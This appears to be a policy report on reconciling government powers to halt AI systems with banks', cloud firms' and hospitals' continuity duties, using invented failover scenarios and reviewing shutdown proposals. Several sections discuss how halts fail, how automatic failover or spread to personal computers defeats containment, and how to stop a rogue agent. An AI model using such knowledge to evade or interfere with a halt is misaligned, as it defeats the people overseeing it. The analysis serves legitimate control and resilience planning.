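Amendments that the British government tabled in August 2026 could make it harder for companies to tell others about a halt order. *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers* (Martin, 2026) reports that the amendments would let ministers order companies in critical sectors to stop buying from a particular technology supplier, or to restrict, disable or remove its products. The power would cover data centres, managed service providers, energy, water, transport and health. Ministers could extend it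 by regulation to anyone they consider to be providing essential services, which could include a bank.

The government would have to publish a notice naming the company that received an order, but not the supplier. It would not have to send the supplier a copy, and it could bar the recipient from discussing the order publicly. The recipient would need written approval before hiring an outside specialist to help it comply.

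Suppose ministers secretly ordered a British data centre to cut off the AI developer whose model checks the Leeds bank's payments. The operator might be able to tell the bank only that the service had stopped. The bank would treat this as an ordinary fault and, with twelve hours left before its limit, try to reach the same model through another cloud. The developer, which might not know about the order either, would probably help. Secrecy could be justified if the supplier were a hostile state's agent who might react to a warning, but it would work badly against a model that many customers can restart.

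### The same morning under three orders

Suppose criminals have taken control of the fraud model and are using it to break into other companies. An Irish developer hosts the model in the same Dublin cloud region as the payment software, with a copy in Frankfurt. No payment goes through until the model has cleared it. The payment company has a two-hour recovery target, and its only fallback is an older model from the same developer.

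The minister could send the order to the cloud company, the payment company or the developer. In each case the order arrives at 10:00 and takes effect at 10:30, so the recovery target expires at 12:30.

If the minister orders the cloud company to close the region, the morning goes like this:

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 10:00 | The cloud company receives the order |
| 10:30 | The Dublin region closes, and payments and the fraud model stop |
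| About half a minute later | The payment company's monitoring program has had three tests without a reply and redirects payments to Frankfurt |
| 10:32 | Payments resume, and the Frankfurt copy of the fraud model checks them |
| 10:50 | The cloud company tells its customers that an authority has closed the region, but does not know which workload was the reason |
| 12:30 | The recovery target expires, 118 minutes after the company met it |
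| 14:00 | The authority discovers that the model is running in Germany, where its order to close the Dublin region has no effect |

The model has been off for two minutes out of three and a half hours. The minister would now have to issue another order or ask the German authorities to act. Every other customer in the region has also had to move or stop.

If the minister orders the payment company to stop using "the fraud model and its variants", the company knows at 10:00 that it must not fail over. Its lawyers do not know whether the older model counts as a variant, so they ask the authority at 10:15. An official replies at 13:15 that it does not, and engineers switch to the older model at 13:20. By then payments have been down for 170 minutes, 50 minutes over the target, even though the order never forbade the fallback. The criminals and the developer's other customers can still use the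 fraud model.

If the minister orders the developer to withdraw the model everywhere, the payment system keeps running and still answers the monitoring program's test requests, so the program does not switch to Frankfurt or raise an alarm. But payments stall because the fraud check never completes. Staff find out at 10:45, when shops start telephoning. By 11:15, after a 45-minute outage, they have switched to the older model, which the developer has left running.

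| Who receives the order | The fraud model | Payments down | Who else loses a service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud company | Off for 2 minutes, then running in Frankfurt | 2 minutes | Every other customer in the region |
| Payment company | Off at the payment company only | 170 minutes | Shops that use the payment company |
| Developer | Off at both sites | 45 minutes | The developer's other customers |

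The durations are invented, and a company that had settled the lawyers' question in advance would have switched models within minutes. But automatic failover would restart the model in Frankfurt whatever the exact times, so the order that harms payments least also does the least to stop the danger. The order to the developer works best here, partly because the developer hosts every copy. However, the developer would have to decide whether the order covered the older model, and if it withdrew both models to be safe, the payment company would have no fallback.

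### An order from another country

A foreign order usually reaches a European firm through its supplier, as the American directive of June 2026 did. DORA gives the firm no exemption for disruptions with a foreign cause. Since the firm must plan for its supplier's failure, it should already have a way to keep operating.

If the US government sent an order directly to the Dublin company, the order would normally have no legal force in Ireland, because one government cannot enforce its orders on another's territory without consent. The company might obey anyway if it had American customers or a subsidiary that the US government could penalise. An Irish supervisor would probably treat compliance as a business decision and expect the company to keep payments running.

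Orders from one member state can also affect firms in another. If Ireland closed the Dublin region, a Spanish bank that rented space there would lose access to it. The Irish government can give orders to companies on its territory, and Article 1(3) protects Ireland's responsibility for public security. The bank could still restart in Frankfurt or Madrid, unless Germany or Spain also ordered a halt.

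A company with operations in two countries is in the most difficult position. Suppose Washington orders an American cloud company to close its German region, while a German authority directs the company's German subsidiary to keep the region open for hospitals. The group cannot obey both. Some countries have blocking laws, which forbid companies to comply with particular foreign measures, and if one applied, the subsidiary would break German law by closing the region. The outcome would probably depend on which government could do the company more harm and on who controlled the software. DORA makes critical suppliers set up a subsidiary in the EU, which gives European authorities someone to deal with, but the American parent may still hold the passwords.

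Britain may soon act against foreign models itself. In September ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks (Howse, 2026, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*). If such a restriction bound British users, the Leeds bank would face an ordinary domestic order, even if the American developer could still offer the model everywhere else.

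### A request without legal force

A government request to halt computing leaves every continuity duty in place. When the American government asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6, its leverage came from voluntary memoranda that the company had signed with the US AI Safety Institute in August 2024, as Perez explains. By May 2026 the arrangement also covered Microsoft, Google and xAI. Agreeing to withdraw a model that banks already used would be much harder than agreeing to delay one.

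If a cloud company cut off a customer because an official had asked it to, the customer could claim breach of contract. Many contracts allow the company to suspend service for security reasons, which could give it a defence, but it would have to show that the danger was real. An order would give it a much stronger defence. A careful company might therefore ask the official for an order, and the workload would keep running in the meantime.

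A financial firm has more freedom to agree to such a request, because DORA's duties mostly concern the ability to recover. If a security agency privately showed the Dublin company evidence that its fraud model was under attack, the company could switch the model off on its own authority. Its supervisor would judge that decision on the evidence, since the agency's request alone would not excuse it.

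### Who pays, and who can go to court

The losses from a halt would fall mostly on people who had no part in it. In the case of the 170-minute payment outage, suppose the company normally handled 500 payments a minute, averaging €30, and earned 10 cents on each. It would miss 85,000 payments and lose €8,500 in fees, while the shops would lose up to €2.55 million in sales. Some shoppers would pay cash or come back later, so the real loss would be smaller.

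Customers would probably recover little of their losses under their contracts. Many contracts contain a force majeure clause, which excuses a party that cannot perform because of an event outside its control, and these clauses often mention acts of government. Such a clause would have a good chance of excusing a cloud company under a halt order, unless the company had provoked the order by ignoring warnings about a dangerous workload.

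Under DORA, contracts must require the supplier to help when an incident affects its service, either free or at a price agreed in advance. They must also provide for the return of the customer's data if the supplier becomes insolvent or closes its business, or if the contract ends. A temporary halt does not clearly count as any of these events, so a payment company whose records were in the closed region might have no express right to get them back until the halt was over. It could perhaps end the contract, because DORA also requires a right to terminate when circumstances could change how well the supplier performs. Even then, the supplier would need permission to open the region and retrieve the data.

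Compensation from the government would depend on the law behind the order. Under NC12, only the operator or provider that officials had acted against could have sought compensation, so the Leeds bank and the shops and households that depended on it would have had no claim.

People not bound by the order may still be able to challenge it. English courts hear claims for judicial review from anyone with a sufficient interest in a public decision, and a bank that lost its payment service because of the order would probably qualify. The main difficulty is that an official order normally stands until a court suspends or cancels it, and a judge is unlikely to do either within a two-hour recovery target, especially if the government's evidence is secret. The firm under the order would therefore have to obey it before any challenge was decided. If a court later cancelled the order, a supervisor would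 have little reason to penalise the firm for obeying it while it was in force.

### Contradiction and delay

The law requires the impossible only if both duties bind the same company, the service cannot run without the halted computing, the continuity rule demands a result, and neither law contains an exception that fits. The Dublin company would not meet all these conditions even if it had no fallback, because it set its two-hour target itself and DORA does not punish it simply for missing that target.

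A clearing house comes closer to having contradictory duties, because its end-of-day deadline has no exception for a halt order, though Article 1(3) might provide one. A cloud company that received opposing orders from two governments would face a contradiction that no clause in either country's law could remove. A company that had to explain an outage to its customers and keep the reason secret might also face one.

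Delay is more likely, and it can happen even when the laws are compatible. One cause is doubt about what an order covers, as with the older fraud model, and another is liability. A cloud company may owe damages if it stops the wrong customer's workload, and may break the order if it leaves the targeted one running. Its lawyers will want to be certain which workload the authority means, and that workload will keep running while they check.

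Essential services that share hardware with the target are a third cause. Cloud companies run many customers' programs on each server. Suppose a dangerous agent runs on 40 servers, each of which also runs 25 programs for other customers. Switching off the servers would stop up to 1,000 other programs, some of which might belong to hospitals or banks. Moving all 1,000 to other machines first would take four hours at a rate of 250 an hour.

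It could avoid that wait by isolating the agent alone, but only if it already knew which programs belonged to the agent. A-Team Insight notes that operators without such records may have to choose between leaving a dangerous system running and disabling unrelated services. A minister who had ordered an immediate halt would probably face the same choice when deciding whether the order covered hospitals that relied on the cloud company.

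## How could continuity duties and halt powers be made compatible?

Firms could obey halt orders without failing their customers if they had another way to deliver each essential service and their spare systems did not restart what an authority had stopped. Perez and Shelby propose reforms that would help with both. Other changes are inferences from electricity law and the tests firms already run.

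### Why a fallback helps a halt and a spare copy hinders it

An order against a model can cover every spare copy and leave a fallback untouched, so fallbacks make a halt cheaper.

Suppose the Leeds bank and several others rely on the same fraud model, and a minister suspects that criminals will use it in an attack costing £2 billion. If the banks have no fallback, halting the model would cost £400 million in missed payments. Even if the halt were certain to prevent the attack, it would be worth ordering only if the attack were at least 20 per cent likely. If fallbacks cut the cost of the halt to £40 million, the threshold drops to 2 per cent.

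A minister who orders a halt when the probability of real danger is 2 per cent will be responding to a false alarm about 49 times in 50. Halts that cause little disruption are good for safety when the danger is real, but they also make it easier to give a careless or politically motivated order.

Spare copies make a halt less likely to succeed. If an authority has a 99 per cent chance of stopping each copy of a model, independently of the others, it has a 98 per cent chance of stopping two copies. If a hundred firms keep two copies each, its chance of stopping all 200 is only 13 per cent.

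The authority could instead make a cloud company turn off automatic failover for a whole region. But hospitals there use the same failover software, so they would lose their protection against ordinary faults until the company turned it back on.

### Shelby's framework for AI dependencies

Shelby's AI Resilience Framework builds on the lists of important services that British financial firms already keep. For each service, the firm records every AI component the service relies on, including components inside products the firm has bought. Shelby warns that such records are often incomplete because teams add AI to a workflow without telling the people responsible for resilience.

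The firm then rates each component by how critical it is to the service and how easily the firm could do without it:

| Tier | Component | What the firm should do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Critical, with no viable fallback | Tell the board, plan an exit and work to create an alternative |
| 2 | Critical, but replaceable or able to drop back to a reduced service | Rehearse the fallback regularly |
| 3 | Not critical, with no viable fallback | Watch that nobody starts using it for something critical |
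| 4 | Not critical and replaceable | Ordinary monitoring |

A customer-service chatbot is in Tier 2 if the firm still has enough call-centre staff to replace it. If the firm cuts those staff, the chatbot moves towards Tier 1 even though the software has not changed.

Shelby also wants firms to set limits on errors as well as outages, because a model can keep answering on time while its answers get worse. Every component above Tier 4 needs a staffed and tested fallback. Firms add up everything they get from each AI provider, since several minor uses can amount to a major dependency.

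A firm preparing for a halt order would also have to check whether the same order could stop its fallback. If an order also covered the Leeds bank's older fraud model, the newer model would move from Tier 2 to Tier 1 just when the bank needed the older one as a fallback.

Shelby advises putting a software layer between a firm's applications and its AI models so that the firm can change provider quickly. The layer would help a bank leave a halted model, but it could also switch to another host still running the same model. The bank would need a similar precaution here, a way to block a named model across all hosts.

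Most of the cost comes from keeping people and systems that AI was supposed to replace, and firms that adopted AI to save money would object. Shelby does not estimate this cost. A security executive argued in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* that smaller companies may struggle most, because they are more likely to depend on the same few frontier models. The framework gives authorities no new powers that they could misuse, but a firm could rate itself too generously, so supervisors would have to check the ratings.

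### Perez's duty to be able to stop

Perez's reforms have two layers. The first is meant to ensure that somebody can stop a dangerous system, and it starts from the observation that an AI agent has at least six places where a halt could take effect:

| Where to act | Who usually controls it | What a halt there can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The model's output | The model provider | Instructions the model has already issued |
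| The agent's connections to tools and services | The firm using the agent | Other routes to the same result |
| The server running the agent's program | That firm or its cloud company | A restart on another server |
| The servers running the model | The model provider | The agent's program and the requests it has already sent |
| The processors | The chip maker or a regulator | Chips already in use, since export controls cover only their acquisition |
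| The power supply | The utility or data centre | Effects outside the site |

Perez would require whoever controls each place where the system can be stopped to maintain the ability to stop it there, and to do so when ordered. None of the forty instruments he surveyed covers the servers, the processors or the power supply. California's S.B. 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have extended a shutdown duty to some operators of large computing clusters. It would also have required developers to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure.

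Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, criticize current proposals for leaving unclear who would order a shutdown, what it would cover and what would justify it. Perez's draft power would settle most of these questions. The agency overseeing an AI system could order cloud companies, model hosts and the gateways between agents and their tools to interrupt a specified activity when necessary to avert serious and imminent harm. The order would have to give reasons, limit disruption to other users and specify who could approve a restart. It would expire after a short period unless the agency again showed it was necessary, and people affected by it could have it reviewed promptly.

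The EU already has a narrower power under Article 93 of its AI Act, which lets the European Commission make the provider of a general-purpose model restrict, withdraw or recall it. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The power applies to the provider, not the infrastructure.

An order to halt computing might depend on voluntary help abroad. Perez recalls that antivirus companies, domain registries and internet providers cooperated voluntarily to contain the Conficker worm, which began spreading in 2008. One participant later said that the coalition "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do". Perez therefore wants a plan that binds every company whose help a halt would need, and wants it in place before an agent goes into use.

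An agency also needs evidence, and the developer that has most of it usually has a financial interest in keeping the model running. Under the EU AI Act, a firm using a high-risk system must report a serious incident to the provider before the authority. Perez proposes that the firm report to both at once, and that credible evidence from the firm trigger an official evaluation and a reasoned decision by a deadline. A water company whose pump controls were malfunctioning could then force the authority to decide whether to act, which the company cannot do now.

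Any mechanism for halting computing is also a target for attackers. A criminal who forged a halt order could shut down a hospital's software without breaking into it, so Perez wants companies to verify both who sent an order and whether the sender has the legal authority to issue it. The AI agent must not be able to interfere with these checks.

The argument over who should control the mechanism is political. FOX 13 Seattle's *Tech leaders, lawmakers push for 'kill switch'* (2026) reports that Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, wants AI companies rather than any government to control any kill switch. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, supports switches under human control. Its co-founder Bill Gates considers a switch "not enough" and prefers continuous automated monitoring, which would supply some of the evidence that Perez thinks authorities lack.

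Some researchers propose chips that stop working unless an authority regularly renews their licence. This would make halts much easier to complete, but it is the riskiest option for essential services because a fault at the authority could shut down all of them at once.

### If the halt fails

Perez's second layer assumes that some halts will fail. Hospitals, banks and utilities would have a duty to sustain a minimum service during an AI-related interruption, such as triaging patients, authorising payments or maintaining the water supply. Regulators in each sector would set the minimum. The fallbacks should not depend on AI, and the authority that orders halts would need a plan for working without the systems it might stop.

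Perez argues that existing continuity law contains no such duty, but he cites only American rules. British banks already have a similar duty, since they must be able to keep payments within their impact tolerance if they lose a model in a plausible scenario.

A legal minimum could be easier to meet than the bank's own limit. Suppose the regulator required banks to send 90 per cent of payments on the day customers made them. The Leeds bank's fixed rules would delay only 18,000 of its 600,000 daily payments, so it would send 97 per cent on time. But its queue of delayed payments would still pass the bank's limit of 50,000 on the third evening. The regulator would need to set a maximum backlog as well as a daily minimum.

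Perez would also delay actions that nobody can undo. If a bank waited an hour before sending large transfers ordered by AI agents, staff would have time to cancel them after a halt. Banks and customers who want instant payments would object, and Perez would limit the delay to actions whose potential harm justifies it. He also wants institutions to keep offline copies of essential records where an agent cannot change them.

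### The emergency-shutdown list

Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, consider how governments could stop a rogue AI that is already running. The three work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California. They offer an initial list of four kinds of measure, which would affect essential services very differently:

- Tracking the system to the machines it is running on, for example through its internet address, would interrupt nothing and would let an authority issue a narrower order.
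- Stricter identity checks by cloud companies, online banks and freelance-work sites would make it harder for the system to spread. They would inconvenience customers and exclude some who cannot prove who they are.
- Last-resort measures might include shutting down parts of the electricity grid, or using weapons that disable electronics over a wide area.
- Circuit breakers in power grids, stock markets and supply chains would stop one failure from spreading to the rest, which is also what resilience regulators want.

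The last-resort measures, unlike the other three, would be incompatible with continuity duties. A hospital can keep running after losing one data centre, but a weapon that disabled electronics across a region could also disable the hospital's backup generators and spare computers. Barnett and colleagues present these measures as topics for research and are unsure that they would work. They think an AI system would be relatively straightforward to shut down while it is confined to data centres, and much harder once it has spread to personal computers. An authority that delays a shutdown too long in order to protect a few services may therefore lose the chance to use a measure that would spare most services.

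The list's wider purpose is also contentious. Barnett and colleagues accept that controls on dangerous AI would significantly expand international government authority. They argue that limited oversight now could avoid much more invasive measures later, but this is unlikely to persuade people who distrust the governments concerned.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) likewise directs containment measures at data centres, networks and power. It accepts that an AI system may survive as long as it cannot operate freely, which would let an authority isolate a server without destroying other customers' data. If nobody can regain control, the paper's approach relies on society's resilience, and the minimum services that Perez proposes would then matter most.

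### A legal excuse for obeying

British electricity law contains a useful model for protecting a firm that obeys a halt order. Under the Energy Act 1976, ministers who direct rolling power cuts can authorise network companies to fall short of their statutory and contractual duties to supply "to such extent as is necessary" to comply with the direction (UK Government, *Electricity Supply Emergency Code*, 2019).

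A halt law could borrow this wording. A firm would not breach a duty to provide or restore a service to the extent that a halt order prevented it from doing so, provided it promptly told its supervisor and used any fallback the order allowed. The Dublin company could then leave its Frankfurt copy off without being penalised, but it would still be liable for never having arranged a fallback. A clearing house that missed its end-of-day deadline would have a much clearer defence than it has now.

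Customers would lose some compensation unless the government paid it instead. They would probably object, as would supervisors who feared that firms would spend less on backups. Some firms might also blame an order for an unrelated outage, so the excuse should cover only losses that the order caused. Since DORA outranks national law, the EU would have to add the clause.

### A ban on restarting elsewhere

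A law could also forbid firms from restarting a halted workload at another site. This is an inference from Perez's warning about restarts. The ban would have to apply to everyone who knew of the order, including customers of the cloud company that received it.

A letter would be too slow, because the Dublin company's monitoring program switches to Frankfurt half a minute after an outage begins. The authority could publish a signed electronic notice before the region closed, and the program would check for one before switching. But if the notice service failed, a program set to switch anyway might restart the halted model. If programs were instead set not to switch, anyone who attacked the notice service could disable failover at every firm that used it.

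The company usually processes 500 payments a minute, so a forged notice that blocked its failover for two hours during an outage would stop 60,000 payments. Notices would therefore need strong authentication and an early expiry date, and the company would need a contact at the authority whom it could call at any hour.

The notice must also identify the workload in a way that software can recognise. A digital fingerprint matches only exact copies of a model's file, so a slightly altered copy would not match. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* reports that Brian Trzupek of the security company DigiCert recommends giving each agent workload its own identity, so that a firm can revoke its access through existing cloud controls. If the identity moved with the agent to its backup site, one revocation could cut off access at both the main and backup sites.

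Cloud companies would object to being liable for a copy they failed to recognise. The British ministers seeking powers to issue secret orders might also object, because a notice that every customer's software can read cannot be kept secret.

### Separating essential services from AI

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that unplugging a whole data centre harms any important non-AI computing inside it, so it recommends housing the two separately. An operator could also unplug only the AI chips, and inspectors could confirm this with cameras or visits. One inference from this advice is that the law could require operators to separate essential services from large AI workloads.

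In the earlier example, a dangerous agent ran on 40 servers that also held 1,000 other programs, and it took four hours to move those programs before the servers could be shut down. If the agent had been on servers reserved for AI, the cloud company could have switched off all 40 immediately. But the company would need more machines, because it could no longer fill unused capacity on the AI servers with other customers' work. It would pass the cost on, and small hosting companies with one building might have to choose between AI customers and others.

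Housing AI in separate buildings would protect hospitals whose computer systems would otherwise share a building with it, but not a hospital whose software sends every scan to a model in the AI building. The operator would still need to know which services depended on the models there, because a minister might wrongly assume that closing the building would interrupt nothing essential.

### Halt drills in existing tests

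Financial firms already practise switching to their spare systems, so a supervisor could ask them to run a version of the test in which the spares must stay off. This is the easiest change because the resilience rules already let supervisors challenge a firm's choice of scenarios. It would also cover firms that depend on a halted system, whereas the rejected British amendment would have required exercises only from data-centre operators.

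A realistic drill can harm customers. If the Leeds bank switched off its fraud model on an ordinary day, it would have to end the drill before the third evening to stay within its limit. It could instead run copies of old payments through the fixed rules, which would harm no customers but would not show how staff cope after two weeks of extra work.

Drills should also include a mock halt order, sent out of hours and with an ambiguous scope, to find out who reads it and whom they call. Staff might then dismiss a real order as practice, or obey a criminal's message that arrives during a drill. Banks would complain about the expense, but without drills they would discover the same weaknesses during a real halt.

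### Priority lists, as in electricity rationing

Britain has a detailed plan for deciding who keeps electricity in a shortage. The UK Government's *Electricity Supply Emergency Code (ESEC)* (2026) divides unprotected customers in each network into 18 groups, each using about 5 per cent of demand. The network company disconnects the groups in turn for three hours. If the company had to keep four groups disconnected at all times, each of these customers would lose power for an average of about five hours and twenty minutes a day.

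Sites on a Protected Sites List stay connected but still have to use less electricity. A site qualifies if losing power would endanger the energy system, put lives at risk in a way the site cannot reasonably prevent, cause prolonged harm to public health, essential services or national security, or do damage worth at least 10 per cent of the site's fixed assets. Under the 2019 version, network companies check every two years whether sites still qualify, and rejected applicants can ask the government to decide.

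A cloud company could use a similar list for computing to decide which customers to move first, or to spare, when it carries out a halt. This is an inference, and the comparison with electricity has limits. In a power shortage, every customer who switches off helps, but a halt succeeds only if one particular workload stops. Rotating shutdowns among customers would be useless, because a dangerous model that ran for 21 hours a day would still be dangerous.

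Electricity planners face a similar problem with shared circuits. If the network company cannot isolate an ordinary customer on the same circuit as a protected hospital, that customer keeps its power. A dangerous agent on the hospital's server could likewise keep running during a halt. The list should therefore protect the hospital's essential service without exempting everything else on the same server or under the hospital's account.

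Compiling the list would take work. Firms would lobby to join it, and those left off, such as online shops, would object. The finished list would also help attackers by showing them which services matter most and where they run.

A priority list works best when there is time to use it. The government's code does not cover sudden shortages, and a newer industry scheme for cuts within a day needs at least eight hours' warning. The Grid Code, which NESO administers as Britain's electricity system operator, gives listed sites no protection in some of the fastest cuts, and even at the stages where it does, protection "cannot be guaranteed". Anthropic had about 90 minutes to withdraw its models in June 2026. A hospital facing a halt that fast would need its own fallback, which the British government also advises listed sites to have for power cuts.
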